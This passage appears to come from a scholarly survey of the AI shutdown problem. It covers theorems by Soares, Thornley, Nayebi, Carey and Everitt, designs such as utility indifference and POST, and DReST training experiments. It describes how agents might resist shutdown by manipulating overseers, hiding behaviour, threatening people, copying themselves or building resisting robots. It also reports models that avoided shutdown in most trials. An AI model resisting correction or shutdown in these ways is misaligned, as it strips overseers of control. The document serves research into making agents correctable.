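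An agent that maximizes the expected value of a utility function U usually has reasons to resist correction. If the programmers replace U, the agent will stop pursuing U, which is a bad result by the standards of U. This holds even if the agent knows that the programmers meant to give it a different function. Penalties for deception would not remove the incentive, because the agent would still gain from misleading people in ways that the definition of deception failed to cover. Soares and colleagues therefore wanted an agent that has no incentive to resist or deceive.

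They studied the simplest kind of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. Let U_N be the programmers' first and possibly mistaken attempt to describe their goals. The agent's actual utility function U should meet five desiderata:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives no incentive to cause a press.
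4. It gives an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The problem would be easy without the last requirement, since an agent that never did anything would satisfy the rest. But pursuing U_N can conflict with building only agents that obey shutdown commands. For example, an agent writing software for construction machinery might have to do extra work to make the machines stop on command. If it cared only about U_N until someone pressed the button, it would skip this work. If it put obedience above everything else, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues left open how much of U_N an agent should give up to ensure obedience.

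### The payoff for shutting down

An obvious design gives the agent its ordinary utility U_N if nobody presses the button, and a fixed payoff c if someone does and it shuts down. Suppose U_N is 10 if the agent leaves the button alone and nobody presses it, and the chance of a press is one half. By manipulating the programmers, the agent can lower this chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but the effort reduces U_N to 9. The expected utilities are:

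- 5 + 0.5c for leaving the button alone
- 8.1 + 0.1c for preventing a press
- 0.9 + 0.9c for causing one

Preventing a press is better than leaving the button alone if c is below 7.75, and causing one is better if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove the general result in two theorems. For any costly action that makes a press less likely, the agent prefers the action to leaving the button alone if c is low enough. The same is true of any costly action that makes a press more likely, if c is high enough. A high c could be dangerous too, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) argues that this problem is not so serious.

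The safe range for c narrows as manipulation reduces the agent's payoff by less, and if manipulation doesn't reduce it at all, only c = 10 is safe. Even that value may not stay safe. If the agent discovers a way to achieve 20 instead of 10, a payoff of 10 for shutting down is too low, and the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press. A payoff that adjusts automatically avoids this problem, but Soares and colleagues found that it fails other desiderata.

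### Thornley's first theorem

In *The Shutdown Problem* (*Philosophical Studies*), Thornley proves three theorems that do not assume expected utility. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent need not literally have beliefs and preferences, as long as it acts as if it did.

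A trajectory is a complete sequence of states of the world and actions by the agent. The lotteries here are over trajectories, with probabilities that reflect the agent's beliefs. The first theorem concerns what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three options. Leave does nothing to the button, Prevent makes a press less likely, and Cause makes it more likely. The choice affects only this probability and not what happens after a press or its absence. The theorem has six conditions:

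- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next step after each action and each possible result. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each present action gives.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. It may still care whether anyone presses the button.
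- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery leaves the whole equally good. If X and Y are equally good, for example, then 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z is as good as 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.
- Transitivity: the same condition as in the expected utility theorem.
- Better Chances: for any probabilities p > q, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a chance p of X, and otherwise Y, to a chance q of X, and otherwise Y.

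An agent that satisfies all six reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers staying on to shutting down, and Cause if it prefers shutting down. The table shows both cases for an agent that maximizes expected utility.

| Action | Chance of a press | Value if staying on is worth 10 and shutdown 0 | Value if staying on is worth 0 and shutdown 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
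| Cause | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

The proof needs no such values. Suppose the agent prefers staying on.

1. After a press, the agent's prospects are the same whichever action it took, except for the record of that action. By Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the agent does not care about this difference in any single trajectory. By Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, it does not care about it in a lottery either. The same is true if nobody presses the button.
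2. By Transitivity, the agent therefore prefers staying on to shutting down whichever of the three actions it took.
3. By Better Chances, it prefers a 0.9 chance of staying on to a chance of 0.5 or 0.1.
4. By Backward Induction, these are the lotteries that the three actions give. Because the record of the action does not matter, the agent prefers Prevent to Leave and to Cause. Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an action if it prefers another available one, so it chooses Prevent.

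Under Option Set Independence, the comparison between two lotteries at each step does not depend on what else is available. If the agent prefers shutting down, the same argument leads to Cause.

An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes behaves the same way here. If it multiplies the 10 for staying on by the square of that outcome's probability, the three actions are worth 8.1, 2.5 and 0.1, so it still chooses Prevent. The theorem does not assume complete preferences either. An agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down can satisfy all six conditions and have no reason to touch the button. The first theorem therefore rules out safe behaviour only for agents that have a preference between the two.

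### Why useful agents have such preferences

Thornley's second theorem shows that an agent can rarely lack such a preference if it distinguishes finely between outcomes. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, the expected utility axiom that rules out preferential gaps. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y. If it prefers Z to X, then it also prefers Z to Y, and if it prefers X to Z, then it also prefers Y to Z. The same holds with X and Y exchanged. The proof uses the fact that, without preferential gaps, a lack of preference can only be indifference. If the agent prefers Z to X and is indifferent between X and Y, Transitivity implies that it prefers Z to Y. The other cases are similar.

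Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. A useful agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one. For each short run, it can therefore be indifferent to at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. If it cares only about the number of facts, it prefers the long run in 15 pairs and the short run in another 15. With a hundred possible numbers of facts instead of six, it could be indifferent in at most 1% of the pairs.

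This count does not show how often an agent would face each pair. An agent that always expected to discover as many facts with a shutdown as without one would have no reason to interfere. But an agent can usually achieve more if it keeps running, so exact ties are probably uncommon in practice.

### Patience and the cost of manipulation

The first theorem also assumes that the agent gives up nothing by choosing Prevent or Cause. In reality, manipulation takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its other goals. Thornley's third theorem suggests that this loss will often fail to deter patient agents.

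The third theorem keeps the three conditions of the second and adds Pareto Indifference, which requires the agent to be indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. A list of utilities can then represent a trajectory. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means 6 at the first step, 2 at the second and shutdown at the third. An agent is patient about an earlier step with utility i and a later one with utility j if it prefers

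⟨**a**, i − e, **b**, j + ke, **c**⟩ to ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩, and

⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩ to ⟨**a**, i + e, **b**, j − le, **c**⟩.

Here **a**, **b** and **c** are the utilities at other steps. In the first comparison, the agent gives up e earlier in exchange for ke later. In the second, it refuses an extra e earlier because it would lose le later. The theorem is that for all values that satisfy both comparisons, at least one of the following is true:

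- The agent prefers ⟨**a**, i − e, **b**, j + ke, **c**⟩ to ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩.
- The agent prefers ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩ to ⟨**a**, i + e, **b**, j − le, **c**⟩.

In the first case, it accepts a loss of e at an earlier step and avoids the shutdown. In the second, it gives up a gain of e and is shut down. The proof compares ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩ with ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩. By Completeness, one is at least as good as the other. If staying on is at least as good, the first case follows from the first patience comparison and Transitivity. If shutdown is at least as good, the second case follows from the second patience comparison.

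Suppose the fact-discovering agent prefers 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, which does not require much patience. It also places no value on a step without facts just before a shutdown, so ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ is as good to it as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, which means it would give up all 50 facts at the first step to delay the shutdown by one step and find 101 facts in that time. A perfectly patient agent, which does not care when it discovers a fact, would give up up to 100 facts at the first step.

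The theorem is about preferences between whole trajectories and does not cover manipulation. Whether the agent would spend resources to influence the button depends on whether it can find a way to do so and how much that would take. Thornley therefore says only that the theorem suggests this behaviour. The practical difficulty is that patience makes agents useful but also makes them willing to sacrifice more to control the button.

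### Examining the conditions one by one

Thornley calls this kind of work constructive decision theory. Descriptive decision theory studies how agents behave, and normative decision theory studies how rational agents would behave. Constructive decision theory studies how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. For each condition of his theorems, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent from manipulating the button. The table summarizes his answers.

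| Condition | Thornley's assessment |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Agents with an automatically adjusted payoff for shutdown violate it. This has some promise, but such agents have other faults. |
| Backward Induction | An agent that did not think even one step ahead would hardly be useful. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | An aversion to manipulation is a natural idea, but developers could not be confident that it was general and strong enough. |
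| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | A useful agent might violate it, but it is hard to see how this would help. |
| Transitivity | The same. |
| Better Chances | Even minimally sensible action under uncertainty seems to require it. |
| Completeness | He was still exploring this possibility. |
| Patience | Developers could train agents to care less about later results, but impatience makes them less useful. |

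At first sight, none of the conditions gets a clear yes to both questions. Thornley concludes that they need closer study and does not claim that the problem is insoluble.

Given the theorems, an agent is safe only if it violates at least one of the conditions. According to Thornley, our confidence that an agent will leave the button alone should therefore be no higher than our confidence that it violates at least one condition. Violating a condition is not sufficient for safety, however. An agent with cyclic preferences among three kinds of coffee violates Transitivity and may still prevent its own shutdown.

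Thornley's method resembles the search for ways around Arrow's theorem. Gibbard relaxed Arrow's conditions and identified every rule that satisfies the weaker ones, but Thornley's theorems do not determine which agents become possible when designers give up a condition.

### Nayebi's proposition about rewards

Developers often train agents to maximize a single stream of rewards. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no such reward function can satisfy all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues across a class of environments with three features:

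- An action called OFF moves the agent permanently to a state with no reward.
- An action called REWIRE permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant, which is more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

The agent may observe its environment only partially, and it discounts later rewards by a constant factor. Suppose this factor is 0.9, ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, and REWIRE gives 3 per step. Ordinary work is then worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, REWIRE is worth 30, and OFF is worth nothing. The agent therefore never chooses OFF while it expects a positive total from continuing, and it tampers with its rewards whenever it can. To show that it may also cause a catastrophe, Nayebi adds a resource that gives half as much as REWIRE, or 1.5 per step, and that the agent can reach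 only through a catastrophic state. This is more than any ordinary reward, so he can construct an environment in which the best policy is almost certain to go through the catastrophe. The argument seems to require that REWIRE be unavailable there, since an agent that could tamper would not need the resource.

Nayebi concludes that the agent violates the second and fifth desiderata, which concern preventing a press of the shutdown button and pursuing the intended goal. The tampering argument supports the claim about goals, because an agent with a guaranteed constant reward has no further incentive to do its job. The argument about shutdown is weaker, because OFF is the agent's own action, and an agent that does not switch itself off unasked is not resisting anyone. The desiderata even rule out an incentive for the agent to press its own button. A proof that the agent resists shutdown would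 need a model with a person who tries to press the button and an action that stops them, as in Thornley's first theorem.

The proposition's assumptions also contain part of its conclusion, since a reward function that gives positive rewards for catastrophes already misrepresents what people want. It is best read as a warning about flawed rewards in environments with strong temptations. Nayebi's solution replaces the single reward stream with several separate rewards in a strict order of priority.

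### A request to shut down as evidence

Thornley's first theorem leaves open what the agent prefers. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that being asked to shut down can change the agent's preferences. He compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but, once its owner asks it to stop, prefers not to eat it and drops it.

Thorstad adds an earlier stage to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that something will go wrong if the agent continues. Suppose staying on is normally worth 10 and shutdown 0, but after a request the agent sees a 5% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. Staying on is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 50 = −40.5. With the same chances of a press as before, Prevent is worth about −36, Leave −20 and Cause −4. The agent chooses Cause, making its own shutdown more likely, because it satisfies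 all six of Thornley's conditions. In this example, it makes the same choice whenever the probability of catastrophe is above about 1%.

Thornley would count choosing Cause as a failure, because he wants agents to leave the button alone. Thorstad drops this requirement, arguing that it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if it would otherwise cause a catastrophe. He is interested in arguments that AI threatens human existence, so he considers only cases where the agent's actions would have consequences on that scale.

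His argument is strongest for these cases and weaker for ordinary corrections. If developers want to shut down a system just so they can replace it with a slightly better one, their request is not evidence of a disaster, and the agent may still value staying on at 10.

The argument also assumes that the agent regards as bad roughly what people regard as bad. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It would learn from people whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would resist if they tried to stop it from drugging them, because their objection would be irrelevant to its goal. Thorstad accepts that someone could defend the case for shutdown resistance by assuming that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. He replies that this assumption needs its own defence, which Thornley's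 argument does not supply. This is a fair point about existential risk, where the conclusion needs agents that ignore even urgent warnings. It matters less to an engineer who wants a shutdown button precisely because nobody can be sure what the agent values.

### Whether training can produce an aversion to manipulation

Thorstad's second objection is that an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Such an agent is not indifferent between obeying a request and trying to thwart it, even if everything that follows is the same, so the first theorem does not apply to it.

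Thornley had considered training agents to dislike manipulating the button, and gave two reasons why this could not provide much assurance. The first is that the aversion might not be general enough. Developers could penalize an agent for blocking a person's access to the button until it reliably stopped. But a powerful agent could also hide its bad behaviour, mislead people with arguments, threaten them, build a decoy button, recruit other agents or make copies of itself that ignored the button. Training against each method separately might produce separate aversions that did not cover a new method. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell these from a general aversion, and the third theorem implies that a patient agent might give up a lot to find a method that training had missed.

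The other reason is that the aversion might be too weak. With the numbers from the table, Prevent is better than Leave by 4, so an aversion worth 5 is enough to stop the agent. If the agent later finds an opportunity that makes staying on worth 100, Prevent's advantage rises to 40, and the same aversion no longer stops it. Tests with small stakes would not have revealed the problem.

Thorstad answers that developers need to train this specific aversion only if agents would otherwise tend to ignore requests and cause catastrophes. An agent that does not always do what people want may still care enough about them to stop when they insist.

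A 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad discusses, also depends on how far training carries over to new situations. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that produce the best behaviour in training, whatever those functions imply elsewhere. If one of these functions makes shutting down the best choice in a new situation, swapping its reward for being shut down with its reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to gives an equally likely function, under which a sufficiently patient agent will not shut down. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to choose shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely, because current systems learn general concepts and apply them to unfamiliar cases. A system that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely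 to steal another. This also counts against Thornley's worry about separate aversions but does not remove it, because methods of manipulation have less in common than kinds of snake do.

Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them to keep requesting problems even though this would shut them down.

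Thorstad considers these results weak evidence of dangerous resistance, because the study covered only one task, no harm was at stake, and clearer instructions mostly solved the problem. The results fit his view that a request can change what a system does. But the models could gain little more than a few solved problems by staying on, so the experiments do not test whether they would still comply under the much larger incentives in Thornley's argument. All three models also date from 2025, and the results may not hold for later systems.

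## 2016 to 2026: agent designs as choices of which condition to drop

Thornley's theorems suggest sorting proposals for safe agents by the condition each one gives up. The proposals are hard to compare, however, because most use their own model and definition of success. The nearest thing to a common framework is Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), which defines several kinds of control for one general shutdown problem and tests three earlier designs against them.

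### Defining control

In their model, the agent acts, a person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent acts again. The person ends up with some utility, where 0 is a neutral level. The agent's second action may not settle whether the system shuts down, since the agent may already have built others that keep running. A policy is the agent's plan for both actions. Carey and Everitt define three properties:

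- Obedience: if the person requests a shutdown, the whole system shuts down for certain, including any agents it has built. This covers requests that the person could make but never does.
- Vigilance: the person requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing has a lower expected utility for them than a shutdown. They may also request one when it isn't needed. A policy ensures vigilance if the person never fails to make a necessary request.
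- Caution: a shutdown would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0.

A policy with all three properties never leaves the person with negative expected utility. The person asks for a shutdown whenever continuing looks worse, and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down gives the person an expected utility of at least 0.

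Another property, non-obstruction, expresses Alex Turner's idea that people are in control if the agent would still serve them after they changed their minds. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of possible changes to a person's values and behaviour if, after each change, the person does at least as well as they would if the agent were shut down. A change preserves vigilance if the person remains vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. Carey and Everitt's main theorem is that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance.

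One direction repeats the argument above. Changing the person's values does not affect whether the agent obeys, and the person is still vigilant, so they still do at least as well as with a shutdown. For the other direction, suppose the agent would ignore some request. We can then change the person so that they make this request and suffer a large loss when the agent ignores it. They are still vigilant, but a shutdown would be better for them. If the person instead fails to make a necessary request, we can change their values so that continuing is disastrous in exactly the cases where they fail to make it. This does not make them less vigilant, because they were already not vigilant in those cases.

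The theorem distinguishes following instructions from correctly guessing what people want. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot is worth 1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, and a shutdown is worth 0. A chatbot that manipulates nobody and obeys every request gives users 1/2 on average. Another chatbot tricks users into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. It also gives them 1/2 on average because it shuts down exactly when it should, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. But if users came to care only about being obeyed, the second chatbot would give them −1.

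The theorem does not rely on caution, so a non-obstructive agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over an electricity network, and leaving it on then does people 40 units of harm, while shutting it down would do 50. A vigilant person would not request a shutdown, although everyone would have been better off without the agent. Even an agent with all three properties could, for example, manipulate people into giving it more computing power if it also cured cancer and the benefits outweighed the harm.

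To search for the best policy among those with all three properties, developers would need the person's true utility function, because caution and vigilance both depend on it. If they had that function, the agent could simply maximize it.

### Indifference to the request

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, is the automatically adjusted payoff that Soares and colleagues examined. If someone requests a shutdown, the agent receives compensation that raises its payoff to what it would have expected without the request. In the earlier example, the agent expects 10 from leaving the shutdown button alone and 9 from preventing or causing a press, however likely a press is. If it finds a way to achieve 20, the compensation also rises to 20.

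The drawback is that the agent plans as if no request could come. If the shutdown mechanism breaks and repairing it would reduce the ordinary payoff from 10 to 9.9, the agent leaves it broken. For the same reason, it may build other agents that ignore shutdown requests.

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a policy that is cautious, ensures vigilance and obeys every request the person actually makes, under four assumptions:

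- Pursuing the ordinary goal as if no request could come always ensures vigilance.
- Whatever the agent does first in pursuing that goal, it can still obey later.
- Under every policy, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
- Every policy is cautious.

The first and last of these assume much of what a designer would want to prove.

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with the broken mechanism. The agent maximizes the sum of its ordinary payoff if no shutdown request comes and its payoff if one does. In the second case, it incurs a large penalty if it fails to shut down. It counts both cases however likely each one is, so it gains nothing by making either more likely. With a penalty of 100, leaving the mechanism broken is worth 10 − 100 = −90 and repairing it is worth 9.9. The agent therefore repairs it and avoids building other agents that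 would ignore a request. Carey and Everitt prove that this design guarantees all three properties if some obedient policy exists and the policies that score best under a large penalty ensure vigilance and are cautious.

Both designs fail when misleading the user helps the agent for some other reason. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulation increases the agent's ordinary payoff, so both kinds of agent manipulate the user. The user then sometimes fails to request a shutdown they want, and their expected utility is −1/4. Indifference removes the agent's incentive to influence the request but gives it no reason to keep people informed.

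### Uncertainty about what people want

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. In this design, the agent's goal is to maximize the person's utility function, but the agent does not know what that function is. A shutdown request is then useful evidence about what the person wants, as in Thorstad's argument.

Suppose an agent has a plan that is worth 10 to a person with probability p and −10 otherwise, while shutting down is worth 0. Going ahead is worth 10(2p − 1) on average. If the person can tell whether the plan is good and will stop it if it is bad, letting them decide is worth 10p on average, which is never less than going ahead. The claim that uncertainty makes agents defer to people rests on this comparison.

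The claim depends on the person's judgment. If they are wrong with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, letting them decide is worth only 10(p − e), and the agent prefers to defer only if e is less than 1 − p. An agent that is 95% sure of its plan will therefore override anyone who is wrong more than 5% of the time. If that confidence is misplaced, the agent will override people when it most needs correction.

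Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is shutdown aligned if the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and the agent can infer the person's values from what it observes, knows what else the person has seen, and controls whether it shuts down. They note that these assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances. In their counterexample, an agent can distort a person's report of which of three actions they want and then correct for the distortion. If the agent is right about how its manipulation changes the report, the person's expected utility is above 2/3, but if it is wrong, their expected utility is −2/3. An agent that left the person alone and followed the report would achieve 2/3 in either case.

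In 2025 the philosopher Sven Neth raised the more general objection that an agent might not value learning about people's preferences, or might learn the wrong ones. Expected utility maximizers never expect to lose by receiving free information, but agents that violate the independence axiom sometimes do. An agent's uncertainty therefore guarantees deference only under further assumptions about both the agent and the person.

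### Preferences only between equal running times

All the designs so far give every policy a single score, so the agent's preferences over policies are complete. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness. His central condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down after the same number of steps.
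- It has no preference between any two trajectories in which it shuts down after different numbers of steps.

Preferences here are patterns of behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two, and has no preference if it chooses at random. An agent that satisfies POST may prefer four facts in a short run to three, but it has no preference between either of these and a hundred facts in a long run. A large enough improvement to the Fabergé egg or the wedding album would produce a preference between them, but under POST no improvement to a run produces a preference between it and a run of a different length.

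Thornley expects POST to be easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown, because whether an action counts as resistance depends partly on human preferences. For example, an agent that delays its shutdown by pleasing its user is doing nothing wrong. Training POST requires only that someone record when the agent shuts down.

One might worry that an agent without a preference would resist shutdown at random. Thornley's answer is that a competent agent chooses between lotteries and gives some probability to every possible time of shutdown. If it gave some time a probability of zero, no later evidence could change its mind. The argument then has three steps:

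1. POST and three further conditions imply that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same times of shutdown.
2. A competent agent that has no preference between several outcomes does not pay to make some of them more likely. If you have no preference between the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel, you won't bribe the owner to bias the spin.
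3. Together these imply what Thornley calls neutrality, or length-neutrality to distinguish it from the voting axiom. Suppose two lotteries allow the same times of shutdown. If X is at least as good as Y given each of these times, and better given at least one, the agent chooses X. The probabilities of the times do not matter.

In Thornley's main example, an agent wants only paperclips, and resisting shutdown uses up resources that would have made one paperclip at the first step.

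| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Chance that it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A length-neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting, whether the shutdown comes early or late. This works even if the agent lacks good values. Thornley argues that resistance nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power, so the same reasoning nearly always applies.

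### Making a length-neutral agent useful

Length-neutrality leaves many ordinary choices undecided. Suppose an agent can earn its user either a dollar now or three dollars at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if the agent is shut down before the next step, and the second is better otherwise.

Thornley adds conditions that settle such choices. For each running time l, the agent's preferences satisfy the four expected utility axioms, so they have a utility function u_l. Choices between coin tosses fix the scales of these functions relative to one another. The agent's preferences are also transitive and satisfy a weak form of independence. If X and Y give each running time the same probability, the agent is indifferent between them if and only if it is also indifferent between a mixture of X with any Z and the same mixture of Y with Z. Thornley proves that the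 agent then chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where X_l is what X gives if the agent runs for l steps, and the sums run over all the possible running times. If a dollar counts equally at every length, taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

The formula does not include the probabilities of the running times. The agent acts like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it cannot affect when it will shut down. By choosing the scales, designers can make it act as if an early shutdown were more or less likely. Thornley contrasts this with Armstrong's agents and a related design by Koen Holtman, which act as if they were certain never to shut down. Those agents would make long-term investments even when they would almost certainly be shut down before the investments paid off.

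The weak independence condition is too strong as stated. Let X be an even chance of ⟨1, shutdown⟩ or ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩, and Y an even chance of ⟨0, shutdown⟩ or ⟨0, 1, shutdown⟩. Both score 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. Now mix each evenly with a third option Z, which is ⟨0, shutdown⟩. In the mixture with X, the average payoff is 1/3 given an early shutdown and 0 given a late one. In the mixture with Y, these averages are 0 and 1. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with Y, although the condition requires indifference. Thornley's main proof uses the condition only when Z shares no running time with X and Y, so narrowing the condition seems enough to repair the theorem.

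Length-neutral agents also violate the full independence axiom, as Thornley points out, so Gustafsson's money pumps threaten them on this axiom as well as on completeness. Thornley replies that such agents would probably find it difficult and resource-intensive to change their own preferences, and that people could make it more so.

### What length-neutral agents still get wrong

Ignoring the chance of shutdown makes an agent reckless. Suppose it can earn its user one dollar by working or two by stealing, and will earn another 100 dollars if it is still running at the next step. Stealing leads to an immediate shutdown 99% of the time, and working 1% of the time. The expected total is about 100 dollars from working and 3 from stealing. The agent still steals, because stealing earns one more dollar whether or not the shutdown comes early. Thornley accepts this drawback, but replies that the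 agent does not stop people from shutting it down, so they can retrain it to care about the law and try again.

The agent may also arrange to resist shutdown if it receives good news. Suppose it earns two dollars in the first two steps and then sees the result of a coin toss. After heads, it earns nothing more and shuts down at step 4. After tails, it will probably shut down at step 3, but if it survives, it earns three more dollars before shutting down at step 4. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist the early shutdown after tails. With the robot, tails accounts for a larger share of the cases in which the agent reaches step 4, which raises the average total in those cases from 2.50 to 3.33 dollars, so the agent builds it. If a dollar counts equally whether the agent shuts down at step 3 or step 4, it would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot, though Thornley notes that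 a cost of one dollar would deter it.

A similar problem arises if surviving a shutdown attempt would be evidence of the agent's power. Suppose that, in the paperclip example, an agent that resisted and survived would expect ten paperclips at the second step instead of two. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists.

Thornley thinks neither problem will matter much in practice. The agent would build the robot in whichever way took the fewest resources, which people would probably notice easily. Surviving after little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only weakly and usually fail. He also expects the agent to find it encouraging if it survives after cooperating, since this suggests people will let it pursue its goals. These replies are plausible, but they are predictions about resource use and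 evidence and do not follow from the theorem.

An agent can also resist shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. This would be unlikely to matter if there were several independent ways to shut the agent down.

### Training agents to choose at random

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained systems to satisfy POST. Their method, DReST, has an agent repeat the same task many times without seeing which running times it chose before. Each time it repeats a running time, the reward for choosing that time again falls relative to the reward for the other times. Since the agent cannot remember its choices, it does best by choosing a running time at random and then performing as well as possible within that time.

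The agent gets two scores. Usefulness is the share of the available points that it earns, given the running time it chose. Length-neutrality is the entropy of its choice, which with two running times ranges from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split. A constant split of about 21 to 79 would score 0.75.

The first agents moved through small grids, collected coins, and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The baseline agents trained on a conventional reward. Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, but later found that the order of the answer options had influenced some results. They reran the experiments with four larger models (Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b), randomized the order, and had the models reason before answering. The table gives the revised results on new tasks. PPO and A2C are two standard training algorithms.

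| System | Usefulness, conventional reward | Usefulness, DReST | Length-neutrality, conventional reward | Length-neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agents, PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Grid agents, A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Four language models | about 1 | 0.99 to 1 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.65 to 0.88 |

The DReST grid agents were more useful than the conventional agents on grids not used in training, by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C. But the conventional agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomness kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

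A second test came closer to shutdown resistance. In one example, a language model writes a brief that will score 3 if the model shuts down after 60,000 steps and 9 if it shuts down after 110,000. The chance of the later shutdown is 35%, but the model can raise it to 75% by writing a script, which lowers the score by 2 in both cases. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a length-neutral agent would refuse to do it. None of the training examples involved probabilities. Compared with conventional fine-tuning, DReST reduced the share of answers in which the model gave up points to influence the shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. When the expected gain was small, the reduction was 17 to 27 points.

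These results suggest that training on POST partly carries over to new kinds of choices. They fall far short of Thornley's theorem, under which a length-neutral agent would never give anything up in such cases.

The usefulness score also leaves out part of what users want. Thorstad describes the intended behaviour as randomizing among the available running times, with no tendency to extend or shorten them. One training prompt offers an analysis that scores 5 after 50,000 steps or 9 after 100,000. A model that splits its choices evenly averages 7 but gets a perfect usefulness score, because it does the best possible work within each running time. A user with no reason to want the shorter run loses two points on average. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley would reply that deployed agents choose between lotteries and so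 would not need to randomize in this way. Cullen and colleagues planned to test whether such agents are useful in the ordinary sense.

They also acknowledge that training an agent to satisfy POST reliably might be as hard as giving it the right values. In that case, POST would be a poor safeguard against an agent having the wrong values.

### Ranked objectives

Nayebi drops the single reward stream that his shutdown proposition was about. His agent instead has five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. Large gaps between their weights enforce the order.

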